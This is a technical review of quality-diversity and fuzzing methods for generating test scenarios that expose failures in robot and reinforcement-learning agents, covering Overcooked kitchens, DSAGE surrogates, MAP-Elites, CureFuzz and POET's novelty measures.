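The task comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. A robot and a simulated person share a kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles and have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each soup, the pair must carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait ten steps, fetch a dish and take the soup to the serving counter.

The search changes 32 numbers, which a neural network turns into a layout. Fontaine and colleagues trained this network on 77 hand-built kitchens based on levels of the commercial games, together with their mirror images. Many of its layouts are unusable, for example because they have no pot or because a wall cuts off the onions. A second program therefore repairs each layout with the changes that carry the lowest total penalty. Moving an object by one tile adds 1 to the penalty and deleting it adds 20. The repaired kitchen must have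 one or two stations of each kind, all within reach of both cooks.

The team tested two ways of planning. Under *centralised planning*, both cooks follow a joint plan computed in advance. Under *human-aware planning*, the robot does not know what the person will do next, so it estimates the probability of each possible subtask, such as fetching an onion. It updates these estimates from the person's movements and chooses its own subtask to minimise the expected cost. The simulated person does whatever is most urgent and ignores the robot. When the two block each other, both move at random until they are free, so the team ran each kitchen 50 times and used the median.

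### Workload, fluency and the score

The three workload axes are all differences, the robot's count minus the person's:

- *Ingredients* counts the onions each cook held. Two soups need six onions, so +6 means that the robot carried them all.
- *Plates* counts the dishes each cook held.
- *Orders* counts the soups each cook delivered, and runs from −2 to +2.

A separate archive used two measures of fluency, or how smoothly the cooks work together. *Concurrent motion* is the share of time both cooks are active. *Time stuck* is the number of steps in which neither cook changes position or direction.

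The score combines the number of soups with their delivery times. If the cooks deliver the first soup at step 20, with 80 steps remaining, and the second at step 60, with 40 remaining, the score is 2 × 10,000 + 40 × 100 + 80 = 24,080. The team then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. A higher score means the cooks did better, so three of the four archives keep the highest-scoring kitchen in each cell, whereas a failure archive would keep the lowest-scoring one.

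The fourth archive does collect failures. Its score is the performance of a robot that is told the person's current subtask, minus the performance of a robot that has to infer it. A kitchen with everything far apart slows both robots, so it scores low. A high score means that the second robot lost time because it did not know the subtask, so the score filters failures by cause before the axes sort them.

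### Contrasting kitchens

Under centralised planning, the kitchens where work was divided most unevenly had the onions, dishes, pot and serving counter lined up along a narrow corridor, and the cook inside the corridor did everything. In the kitchens where work was divided evenly, the stations stood next to each other and both cooks could easily reach all of them.

Human-aware planning produced uneven work in another way. In one kitchen, all the stations stood in a row, and whichever cook reached the leftmost onion dispenser first blocked the other and did every task alone. In kitchens where the work was split evenly, the cooks often didn't need to coordinate because each had a pot close by. On the fluency axes, the best kitchens had two pots and two onion dispensers within easy reach, and the worst had long corridors where one cook had to wait for the other to come out.

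### Why a tester could not set these cells directly

The corridor kitchens show why no single layout parameter determines the division of work. If the two cooks swapped starting places, the ingredient difference would presumably change from +6 to −6, even though no counter or pot had moved. A grid of pot count and corridor width would therefore put kitchens with opposite divisions of work in the same cell. People who later played in these kitchens said open space, the number of pots and the positions of the stations all affected the collaboration.

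Kitchens with different layouts can still lead to the same division of work. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes an experiment with 6,000 generated Overcooked kitchens in which the generator avoided duplicates by comparing tiles. Two kitchens could pass this check and still lead players to work together in the same way. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), on generated scenes for industrial robots, likewise notes that different layouts may not require different abilities from a policy, and describes finding the variations that matter as an open challenge.

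On the outcome axes, however, the search did only modestly better than random sampling. Fontaine and colleagues used CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES and steers towards scenarios that improve the archive. After 10,000 kitchens, one run had filled 624 fluency cells, compared with 563 for random sampling. Over five runs each, the difference in coverage was significant (p = 0.013). The additional kitchens included some with narrow dead-end corridors, which random sampling rarely produced. The difference is much smaller than for the robot arm's rationality axis.

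### One workload, several coordination problems

A workload value shows who did the work but not why. An ingredient difference of +6 could come from a sensible plan that left the person outside the corridor or from a robot that blocked the way, and engineers would want to fix only the second.

The order axis has a further weakness, because a difference of 0 can mean that each cook delivered one soup or that nobody delivered any. The archive of failures contains two kitchens for which this could matter:

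1. The person picks up an onion just as the robot puts the last one into the pot. No pot has room for another, so the person walks to the full pot and waits there, in the robot's way. The mechanism is a gap in the simulated person's rules.
2. The cooks get stuck in a corridor, and a random move takes the person back towards the onions. The robot wrongly concludes that the person wants an onion, and does not back out to let the person reach the dishes. The mechanism is the robot's habit of inferring intentions from changes in distance.

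Rewriting the person's rules would presumably fix only the first failure, and changing the robot's inference only the second. If neither team delivered a soup, both kitchens would have an order difference of 0. Only the onion and plate counts could then distinguish the kitchens, and those counts measure neither mechanism. Fontaine and colleagues identified both problems by watching what the cooks did.

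### From simulated partners to people

A kitchen's outcome cell also depends on the partner. When the team made the simulated person take a random action 10% of the time, the kitchens' new positions in the archive of good performance correlated with their old ones at 0.68 on the ingredient axis and 0.39 on the order axis. With random actions half of the time, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.08. Some of the movement came from the random steps that free stuck cooks, since even with the person unchanged, the correlations were only 0.85 and 0.66.

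The team then asked 27 people to play online with the human-aware robot. Each person played in 12 kitchens from the archives: three with evenly divided work, three with unevenly divided work, three with high fluency and three with low fluency. The table compares the measures for opposite types of kitchen.

| Measure | Result with real people |
|---|---|
| Ingredient difference | larger in the uneven kitchens (z = 3.968, p < 0.001) |
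| Order difference | larger in the uneven kitchens (z = 2.568, p = 0.01) |
| Plate difference | no significant difference |
| Concurrent motion | higher in the high-fluency kitchens (z = 4.541, p < 0.001) |
| Time stuck | no significant difference |

The workload comparison measured only how unequal the shares were, not which cook did more. It is good evidence that the archive captured real differences between kitchens, even though the robot ran the same program in all of them. In the comparison of time stuck, people quickly resolved blockages by giving way, so some of the blockages in the archive may reflect the simulated person's behaviour more than the robot's.

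### What each placement costs

Finding a kitchen's workload cell requires simulating the cooks at work, whereas counting its pots does not. Each experiment evaluated 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors. If all the processors were busy throughout, each kitchen took roughly 9 to 13 minutes of processor time. Much of that time went to kitchens that the archive then rejected, because a kitchen's cell was known only after the simulations had run.

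A surrogate model can make many of these placements in advance, but it may get them wrong. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) introduced DSAGE, a method that keeps two archives, one filled by prediction and the other by simulation.

1. Generate random environments, simulate the agent in each, store the results in the real archive and train the surrogate on them.
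2. Start an empty second archive and run an ordinary archive search in it, using predicted scores and predicted cells. This takes about 1.5 million predictions.
3. Divide the second archive into small blocks of cells and pick one random elite from each block.
4. Simulate the agent in the chosen environments and place them in the real archive according to what actually happened.
5. Retrain the surrogate on the enlarged data, discard the second archive and return to step 2 until the budget of simulations is spent.

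The surrogate first predicts a map of how often the agent will visit each tile, then uses the map to predict the score and the axis values. The map is an intermediate target that is closer to the agent's behaviour than the layout alone.

### How many simulations DSAGE saved

The team tested DSAGE with a trained agent in mazes and a planning program in Super Mario levels. Each grid had one axis for a setting and one for an outcome. The maze grid used the number of wall tiles and the length of the agent's path, and the Mario grid used the number of certain tiles in the upper half of the level and the number of jumps. The scores rewarded solvable mazes and completed levels, so these were collections of varied behaviour rather than failure archives. In the mazes, failure appears on the path axis, where 648 steps means that the agent never reached the goal.

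DSAGE needed about 33,900 maze simulations to match the QD-score that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. With the full budget, DSAGE filled 40% of the grid's 41,472 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 25%, calculated from its score of 10,481, since every valid maze adds 1 to the score. On Mario, DSAGE reached a fixed score after about 2,460 simulations, while CMA-ME needed 5,760. A basic version of DSAGE without the tile map or the selection in step 3 did worse on Mario than CMA-ME, which uses no surrogate.

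The 1.5 million predictions in one round took about 90 seconds. Simulating them one after another, at an average of 3.5 seconds per maze, would have taken two months. Although they ran fewer simulations, maze runs that used the selection in step 3 took about 30 hours, compared with 4 to 5 hours for those without it, because they retrained the surrogate about 220 times instead of six or seven.

### When the surrogate predicts the wrong cell

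The surrogate almost never predicted the exact cell. In a check on one finished run per game, only 0.06% of the mazes and 2.0% of the Mario levels landed in the predicted cell. The outcome axis caused most of the error on the maze grid. Predictions of the wall count were off by 0.37 tiles on average, less than one cell. Predictions of the path length were off by 97 steps, or about 24 intervals of four steps each.

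Step 4 uses the simulated result, so these errors don't put scenarios in the wrong cell of the real archive. But they waste simulations when many environments with different predicted cells share a real one. When Bhatt and colleagues simulated everything in the predicted archive, the environments landed in only 47 distinct real cells per 100 mazes and 41 per 100 Mario levels. Simulating only one environment from each block raised these figures to 97 and 94. Each mispredicted environment also becomes training data, and this repeated correction explained most of the benefit of smaller batches. Training the surrogate for longer on the same data helped much less.

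For a tester, it is a more serious error when the surrogate predicts that a failing scenario will be harmless. Another scenario may then keep it out of the predicted archive, so it is never simulated and the real archive doesn't show that a failure was missed. Adding a few randomly chosen scenarios to each batch would give the tester a chance of finding such failures.

Even if every failure were placed correctly, the archive might not separate failures with different causes. One DSAGE archive has two outcome axes, the share of the maze explored and the number of repeated visits. Two neighbouring examples in it both show the agent stuck in a small area. In one, the agent sees the goal several times but never gets round the wall in front of it. This looks like a different weakness from failing to find the goal at all, but the axes do not record what the agent saw.

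### From mazes to people and robots

In 2023 the same group extended the method to the robot arm with bottles and to the package-labelling task. The surrogate now predicts separate maps of where the person and the robot will move. Bhatt and colleagues tried two versions, one of which also uses the surrogate's gradients to calculate which changes to a scenario should help. The table shows QD-scores after 10,000 simulations. Scores are comparable only within a row. CMA-MAE, a newer relative of CMA-ME, was run without a surrogate.

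| Grid | Kinds of axis | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | Better surrogate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle spacing and user noise | both setting | 11,758 | 17,972 | 21,400 |
| Box spacing and highest wrong-goal probability | setting and outcome | 67,731 | 87,400 | 112,962 |
| Robot path length and waiting time | both outcome | 18,435 | 15,612 | 19,262 |

Surrogates had the smallest lead over MAP-Elites on the outcome grid, though one might expect them to help most there because cells on outcome axes are hard to find. The lead was 82% on the setting grid, 67% on the mixed grid and a statistically insignificant 4% on the outcome grid. Small shifts of the boxes were enough to vary the robot's path, so MAP-Elites filled much of the outcome grid without a surrogate.

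When predicting cells, the method used the surrogate to estimate spacing and user noise along with the outcomes, although these settings could be calculated directly. Only about 2–4% of predictions fell in the right cell on any of the three grids. Calculating the setting axes exactly and predicting only the outcomes would remove this error entirely on the bottle grid and partly on the mixed one.

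The surrogate saved both simulations and time on the package task, where a scenario takes a couple of minutes to run. On the bottle task, where a run takes only seconds, the surrogate searches took longer than the others to reach the same score.

The advantage also disappeared when the search could change the person's speed and rationality in the package task. CMA-MAE then scored 120,687 and the better surrogate version 120,790. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that these parameters change the person's path so much that the outcome becomes hard to predict. Both scores were higher than before, but the failures fell into broadly the same categories.

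Two scenarios from the outcome grid suggest that its axes can separate some failure mechanisms. In one, the robot misjudged which box the person wanted, headed for the same box and had to go back to another. In the other, the robot and the person worked smoothly until the last box left for each of them was the same one. The first failure lengthens the robot's path, and the second adds waiting time. But a long path could also come from boxes placed far apart.

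### Newer surrogates and a cheaper kind of outcome axis

Later work has tried to predict outcomes more accurately. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) used a surrogate that estimates the probability of failure from the environment's settings alone, and sought variety in those settings. *DreamTest* (2026) learns to simulate the agent's episode step by step, including its next action. It predicted failures better than competing methods in all five test environments, with average gains of up to 44% on a small simulated car and 145% on a parking task. DSAGE's tile map doesn't record the order of events, which is why jumps were hard to predict. A simulated episode keeps that order, so a tester could in principle calculate outcome axes from it.

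*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies that follow written instructions. The search changes 25 numbers, including object positions, lighting and camera angle. The archive axes are the policy's internal activations at the start of a run, compressed to two numbers. These are outcome axes by the definition used here, because another policy would give different values, but they require only a single time step.

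A tester could therefore find the cell first and skip the full run if that cell already holds a strong failure. Zhao and colleagues still run each environment four times to estimate how often the policy fails. They score an environment zero if all four runs fail, because they also want successful runs for retraining. With a deterministic simulator and policy, all four runs would end the same way and every environment would score zero, so a tester would need another score.

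The axes describe the policy's first reaction to a scene, before it has made any mistake. The archive would therefore merge two runs that begin alike but later fail for different reasons.

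## Reinforcement learning policies tested by what they did before failing

Mazouni and colleagues (2024) tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their search changed only the starting conditions of each run, and they indexed the archive only by what the policy then did.

The researchers did not use parameters such as gravity as axes because parameters "do not behave". This reasoning comes from robotics, where such archives are usually used to find good policies. Each candidate there is a policy, and its cell describes how it solves the task, for example which way a robot leaves a maze. In testing, the candidate is only a starting condition, so the researchers used the behaviour that followed from it. This also let them reuse axes that others had already designed for the same tasks. These reasons show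 only that parameters do not describe behaviour, not that they would make bad axes.

Each start was scored by the total reward the policy collected, because a pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance. MAP-Elites looked for the starts with the lowest totals.

### Three tasks and their axes

| Task | What the search changes | Outcome axes | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: bring a spacecraft down on a pad | sideways and vertical push at the start, each from −1,000 to 1,000 | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | crashing or leaving the screen |
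| Bipedal Walker: cross rough ground on two legs | 15 pieces of terrain, each flat, a pit, steps or a stump | position relative to the goal and tilt of the body, both averaged over the run | the body touching the ground |
| Taxi: fetch a passenger and deliver them on an 18 × 13 map | positions of taxi, passenger and destination | actions needed for the pick-up and for the drop-off | hitting a wall or taking an illegal action |

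The taxi's axes are defined as outcomes, but for a well-trained taxi they are close to scenario settings. If it always takes the shortest route, anyone can work out both numbers from the map before it sets off. The lander's axes depend much more on the policy, which can fire the engines in many ways after the push and before the lander reaches the ground.

The researchers ran each search ten times, with different random seeds and 5,000 tests each time. The archive was a grid of 50 by 50 cells. MAP-Elites used random starts for its first 1,000 tests. The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random testing and two other searches. *Novelty Search* ignores the score and favours behaviour far from any already observed. *MDPFuzz*, a tool for testing policies, mutates starts whose reward changes a lot after a small disturbance. It keeps a mutated start for further use if the reward dropped or the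 run passed through an unusual sequence of states.

### More failures, and sometimes more failing cells

The table gives the median number of failures relative to random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

Mazouni and colleagues call these "distinct faults", but they count distinct inputs. Two nearly identical pushes that send the lander into the same rock count as two faults. MAP-Elites readily produces such pairs because it makes small changes to scenarios that have already gone badly.

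Counting failing cells helps show how much of the increase was repetition. On the walker and the taxi, no search filled significantly more failing cells than random testing, so the walker's extra failures lay mostly in cells that random testing could also have filled. On the lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more failing cells than random testing, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. MAP-Elites also found about three times as many failures as random testing there, so its number of failures per failing cell was nearly the same (3.06 / 2.89 = 1.06 times the random figure).

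Those cells lie along the axes that guided the two searches, so this count favours both searches. The researchers therefore added a second measure, based on each run's final state. For each failing run, they averaged the distance to the three most similar final states. On the lander, this distance was up to 30% shorter for MAP-Elites and Novelty Search than for random testing. Their failures were therefore less varied than random testing's by this measure, although they were much more varied by the cell count.

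### The moment of measurement

The lander can survive its first contact with the ground and fail later while sliding towards the pad. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites and Novelty Search found many different first landings that ended in a collision with the same edge of the terrain. An archive indexed by first contact spreads these runs over many cells, whereas one indexed by final position would group them in one cell and keep a single example.

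The second measure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because failures lie closer together when there are more of them. If points fill a region of *d* dimensions evenly, multiplying their number by *m* multiplies the distance between neighbours by *m*^(−1/*d*). With 3.06 times as many failures, this effect alone would shorten the distance by 31% if three of the lander's eight state values varied freely, but by only 13% if all eight did. How much of the 30% reduction reflects a shared ending therefore depends on how many of those values differed between failing runs.

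Even if every run did hit the same edge, the runs might not share a cause. Suppose two landers touch down far apart, slide, and strike the same rock. If the policy has never learned to stop a slide, one repair fixes both, and the first-contact axes have split a single fault. But if one lander came down in the wrong place because the policy corrected a sideways push too late, and the other because the policy cut the main engine too early, an archive of final positions would merge two faults.

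A tester could narrow down when the decisive mistake happened by restarting the simulator at first contact with a better policy in control. If that policy reaches the pad, the mistake came after contact. If even a very good policy can't save the craft, the mistake came earlier, and how the lander came down is more useful to record than what it did afterwards.

In other runs, the craft hits the ground hard enough to crash on first contact, so its vertical speed describes the crash itself. If the craft leaves the screen, the archive uses the last values observed. The same two axes therefore record an early stage of some failures and the end of others, so two neighbouring cells can hold runs measured at quite different stages.

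The walker's axes average the whole run, which also obscures the order of events. A robot that walks well and then topples backwards can have the same average tilt as one that leans slightly throughout. The averages also depend on how long the robot survived, since one that falls early never gets near the goal.

### The setting grid nobody ran

The lander has only two parameters because the researchers fixed the simulator's randomness, and with it the terrain. A 50 by 50 grid of sideways and vertical push, with cells 40 units wide in each direction, would have had 2,500 cells, the same number as the behaviour archive. The budget would have allowed two tests in every cell. Mazouni and colleagues did not compare such a grid with the behaviour archive, and neither did any of the later studies discussed here.

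Random testing gives a rough idea of the result, because it already covers most of such a grid. With 5,000 random pushes, the chance that a given cell stays empty is about e^(−2), or 13.5%, so about 2,160 of the cells would receive at least one test. MAP-Elites on the setting grid would probably behave much like random testing. Once nearly every cell is full, choosing elites evenly means choosing pushes evenly, and small mutations leave them spread out. The behaviour archive works differently if most ordinary landings fall into a few cells near the pad, as seems likely. Choosing evenly among its cells would then select unusual landings, where failures are common, far more often than random choice would.

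On this reasoning, the setting grid would have found about as many failures as random testing, and the behaviour archive up to three times as many. But testing the centre of each cell in the setting grid once uses only half the budget and is certain to hit any square block of failing pushes at least 40 units wide. The finished map would also show which pushes the lander cannot handle, whereas the behaviour archive shows where the lander touched down, and an engineer has to look up the push that sent it there.

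The closest substitute is *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026). Their method has no archive. It places each new test in the emptiest part of the parameter space, beginning at the edges, where they expected the hardest tasks. On a different lander policy, with pushes of up to 1,500, it needed 70 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 533 for random testing and 567 for MAP-Elites, which indexes its archive by behaviour.

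Much of the gain came from guessing correctly where to look, since this lander failed in one corner of the parameter space. On another task, in which a car has to gather speed to climb a hill, Lin and colleagues guessed the middle, but the failures were off to one side. Their method needed 444 tests, compared with 96 for MDPFuzz.

Time to the first failure is also a weak test of the behaviour archive. Lin and colleagues reused the lander settings from Mazouni's team, which start with 1,000 random tests. Of 100,000 random pushes, 164 made this policy fail, so if Lin's team kept that initial step, about four in five searches would have found their first failure before MAP-Elites mutated any elites. In that case, MAP-Elites and random testing should nearly tie.

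Their maps of the parameter space are more informative. Across eight training algorithms and three tasks, many failures formed solid blocks, although others were scattered. A grid of settings would split such a block across neighbouring cells, as with the invented car's column of sharp bends. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, MAP-Elites indexed by behaviour instead missed a group of failures that began with the cart far to the left and barely moving. Lin and colleagues report that extra tests were unlikely to find them. No one has checked whether those failures had a separate cause.

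### Four pairs of axes on one walker

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the walker experiment with three more pairs of outcome axes, chosen from a set of measures that also included joint force, time spent with both feet off the ground, and hip angle and speed. Random testing does not use the axes, so any change in the search's lead over random testing comes from how the axes steered the search.

MAP-Elites beat random testing by 11.5% to 30% with all four pairs, while Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. The researchers attribute the difference to MAP-Elites keeping the lowest-reward run in each cell, which moves it towards failure even when the axes are unhelpful. Novelty Search follows only the axes, so it finds many falls when unusual values on them tend to come with falls, but wastes tests when those values tend to come with odd but safe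 ways of walking.

A tester who doesn't know which outcomes matter is therefore safer with MAP-Elites, but will miss Novelty Search's best result. The four pairs were equally disappointing for separating failures. No search filled clearly more failing cells than random testing with any of them, even where it found almost twice as many failures.

### Curiosity instead of axes

A search can also look for unusual behaviour without axes. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CureFuzz, a tool built around two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to copy the first one's output for every state that the tested policy passes through. It copies less accurately on unfamiliar kinds of state, so its average error over a run measures how unusual the run was. CureFuzz is more likely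 to mutate starting states whose runs had a high error, a low reward, or a final state that shifts a lot after a small disturbance.

CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz on all five agents tested in 12-hour searches, from 46% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system to 422% more on the walker (658 against 126). Without the curiosity score, its count fell to 367 on the walker and from 295 to 46 on one driving agent. This is good evidence that novelty over the whole run can guide a search without anyone choosing an outcome first.

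The evidence that CureFuzz found more kinds of crash is less clear. He and colleagues divided the environment's states into a grid and counted each cell with a crash in it as a distinct crash, so the size of CureFuzz's lead depends on how fine the grid is. With five intervals per dimension, CureFuzz found 10.0 distinct crashes for one driving agent, 11% more than MDPFuzz's 9.0. With 100 intervals, it found 89.4 for the same agent, three times MDPFuzz's 29.8.

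MDPFuzz was also a weak baseline. Its check for unusual states took about 0.97 seconds per test on the walker, which limited it to about 44,500 tests in 12 hours. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, had already found serious bugs in the original code. They also found that in most cases the tool uncovers more faults without the check.

### A retest against the clock

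In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave all these methods 12 hours on the same computer, with an updated MDPFuzz. They counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy could complete the same course. To measure variety, they clustered the failures twice, by starting conditions and by recorded movements. The results for the walker are averages over five runs. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if the run resembles previous ones.

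| Search | Tests | Failures | Share that failed | Clusters by start | Clusters by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Behaviour archive of Mazouni's team | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 8.0 | 2.0 |

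Each test was three times as likely to produce a failure with the behaviour archive as with random testing, but the archive ran fewer than a third as many tests and found slightly fewer failures in total. Its overhead is worthwhile only where the simulation is slow. In a detailed driving simulator, where each search ran only about 2,000 tests, the archive found 195 failures against 157 for random testing. Its results varied so much between runs, however, that this lead may be due to chance.

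CureFuzz's count was exactly 1,000 in every run, the same as the number of starting scenarios it received. It probably drops each scenario after its first crash, which would limit the total to 1,000. Kang and colleagues also say that its strict pruning ends the search early.

The clusters support the earlier finding about variety. When failures are clustered by behaviour, the archive's 16.4 clusters are no real improvement on the 15.8 from random testing. SeqDivFuzz found failures on more varied terrain, but the falls varied little, and Kang and colleagues conclude that different inputs need not lead to different behaviour. The SeqDivFuzz row is based on only 97 failures, though, and two is probably the fewest clusters the clustering method can return.

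### Falls, clusters and retraining

Kang and colleagues examined four of the walker's falls to see whether behaviour clusters match causes. Two falls from one cluster began with unsteady footing at low speed and ended with the robot pitching forward. Two from another began with the body leaning back and ended in a backward fall. The researchers take this as a sign that different clusters have different root causes. Four falls are a very small sample, though, and the direction of a fall is a symptom rather than a cause. One weakness, such as slow correction of the body's tilt, could produce both forward and backward falls.

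Their retraining experiment is closer to a repair test. They retrained the walker on the failures one tool had found, then ran every tool again. The table gives the change in the number of failures.

| Failures used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Behaviour archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour archive | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |

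Kang and colleagues credit the behaviour archive with the largest improvement from retraining on a tool's own failures, 41.5%. But retraining on the failures found by random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz reduced the archive's failure count even more. The 41.5% drop therefore doesn't show that the archive had collected the walker's main faults. If it had, the other tools should also have found fewer failures after retraining on the archive's failures, but random testing, MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz all found more.

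SeqDivFuzz's small collection from varied terrain was the only one that reduced the count for every tool. This suggests that varied settings help, at least for repair, although SeqDivFuzz also used the policy's behaviour to choose its tests. Retraining can also damage skills that the policy already had, so a rise in another tool's count may come from new faults as well as from old ones missing from the archive.

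## Terrain settings against agent performance in evolving environments

Researchers who evolve agents also have to decide when two situations count as different, and two groups have compared settings with behaviour as the basis for deciding. POET and its successor train walking robots on obstacle courses that the program generates as it runs, while QED collects controllers for robot swarms. Neither project collects the failures of a fixed agent, and QED keeps the best candidate in each cell, so only some of their findings apply to a failure archive.

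### Terrain numbers as a measure of novelty

The algorithm in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) starts with one two-legged walker on flat ground. It repeatedly mutates the courses, trains a separate walker on each, and tries walkers on one another's courses in case a skill learned on one helps on another. Walkers earn points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

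Eight numbers describe a course: the lower and upper limits for stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET rejects a new course if the walker inherited from the parent course scores below 50 or above 300 on it, since such courses are too hard or too easy to teach much. From the rest, it selects the courses whose numbers differ most from those of earlier courses, measured by the average distance to the five most similar ones. This distance depends only on the settings, so computing it doesn't require running a walker.

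The numbers give ranges, and a random seed determines the actual obstacles. Two courses with the same ranges therefore count as identical even if one has much taller stumps. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that one set of parameters can produce many environments, each leading to different behaviour, and call it "futile" to measure novelty from parameters alone. The POET team objected instead that somebody has to choose the terrain features by hand for every new kind of task, and that the search then looks for variety only in those features.

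### Five walkers on three courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues replaced the terrain numbers with a ranking of agents in *Enhanced POET* (2020) because they reasoned that a new kind of challenge should change which agents do well. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it can step over high stumps and ranks first on terrain that has them.

The following scores are invented. A5 is the walker with the raised leg.

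| Course | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 330 | 290 | 270 | 250 | 215 |
| Stumps | 180 | 150 | 120 | −40 | 240 |
| Steps | 160 | 130 | 95 | 70 | 210 |

The calculation has five steps:

1. *Evaluate.* Run every walker on the course, including the archived ones, and record its score.
2. *Clip.* Raise very low scores to a lower limit and reduce very high ones to an upper limit. With limits of 50 and 300, A4's −40 on the stumps becomes 50 and A1's 330 on flat ground becomes 300.
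3. *Rank.* Replace the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best.
4. *Compare.* Take the Euclidean distance between the rank lists of two courses.
5. *Average.* The novelty of a course is its average distance to the five most similar courses, as in the original POET.

After step 3, the lists look like this.

| Course | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
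| Flat | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Stumps | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

From flat ground to stumps, four walkers each drop one place and A5 rises from last to first, so the distance between the two terrains is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The distance between stumps and steps is zero.

Comparing the courses by their terrain settings gives a different result. Suppose the stumps and the steps are both up to 2 units high and the courses' other settings are the same.

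| Pair of courses | Distance by settings | Distance by ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and stumps | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Flat and steps | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Stumps and steps | 2.8 | 0 |

Stumps and steps have the most different settings of any pair, but they rank the agents in the same order, so an index based on rankings treats them as a single challenge. A tester would want them merged if both obstacles trip walkers that don't lift their feet high enough, because a grid of terrain settings would split that one weakness across two cells. But if A5 clears the stumps because of its raised leg and the steps because of a longer stride, which is also possible, the ranking would merge two different difficulties.

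### The same diversity for more computation

To compare the two measures, Wang and colleagues ran POET on its original terrain and changed only the novelty measure. They graded the courses POET created and solved according to how many of three conditions each met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. A course was challenging if it met one condition, very challenging if it met two, and extremely challenging if it met all three.

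The ranking measure produced the same diversity and levels of challenge as the terrain numbers, but needed 82.4% (± 7.31) more training steps.

The three conditions are themselves terrain settings, so this comparison favours the measure that spreads courses along those settings. Wang and colleagues describe this hand-designed measure as the best one could expect for the task. The ranking impressively caught up without using terrain settings such as stump height. However, the experiment did not measure whether the ranking led to courses that demanded more varied skills, which was the reason for ranking agents in the first place. On this terrain, at least, it is too harsh to call the parameters "futile".

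The ranking is more useful when nobody knows which settings matter. Wang and colleagues later used a small neural network to set the height of the ground at every point, which produces shapes that a few numbers for stumps and gaps cannot describe. With this terrain, the ranking, and a stricter rule for moving walkers between courses, the number of new courses created and solved was still rising at the end of a run. In the original POET, it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The researchers attribute this plateau to the original's limited set of obstacles, so the ranking alone does not explain the difference.

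### Testing with a panel of agents

A tester usually has only one agent, which can be ranked in only one way, so every course would get the same ranking. Two agents can be ranked in two orders, and five in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120. To use the measure, a tester would need several agents, perhaps older versions of the driving software or products from other companies.

The panel members would also have to be good at different things. Wang and colleagues' walkers were mostly specialists that did poorly away from their own courses, so their ranking changed a lot from course to course. Five nearly identical software versions might swap ranks over tiny differences in score, because ranking treats a one-point lead the same as a 100-point lead.

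Every agent on the panel must run each new course. POET already made many of these runs to decide which walkers to move, but a tester would have to add all of them. Even with this overlap, a full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, kept the ranking measure but let the walkers' neural networks grow. One run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, and they had enough computing time for only two per method.

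The advantage of a fixed panel that leaves out the system under test is that its ranking would stay the same when engineers changed the software. The ranking would therefore behave like a setting axis, and testers could compare archives from different versions cell by cell.

The most serious problem is that this distance cannot separate courses that defeat every agent. Suppose one course has a gap too wide for any of the five walkers and another has a wall too high for any of them. All ten scores fall below 50, so clipping makes them equal and the walkers tie on both courses. The distance between the courses is therefore zero, although the two failures probably require different repairs. This does little harm in POET, which discards such courses, but a tester is looking for these failures and wants to keep them apart. Removing the clipping would help only if the ranking of the walkers' raw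 scores reflected why they failed.

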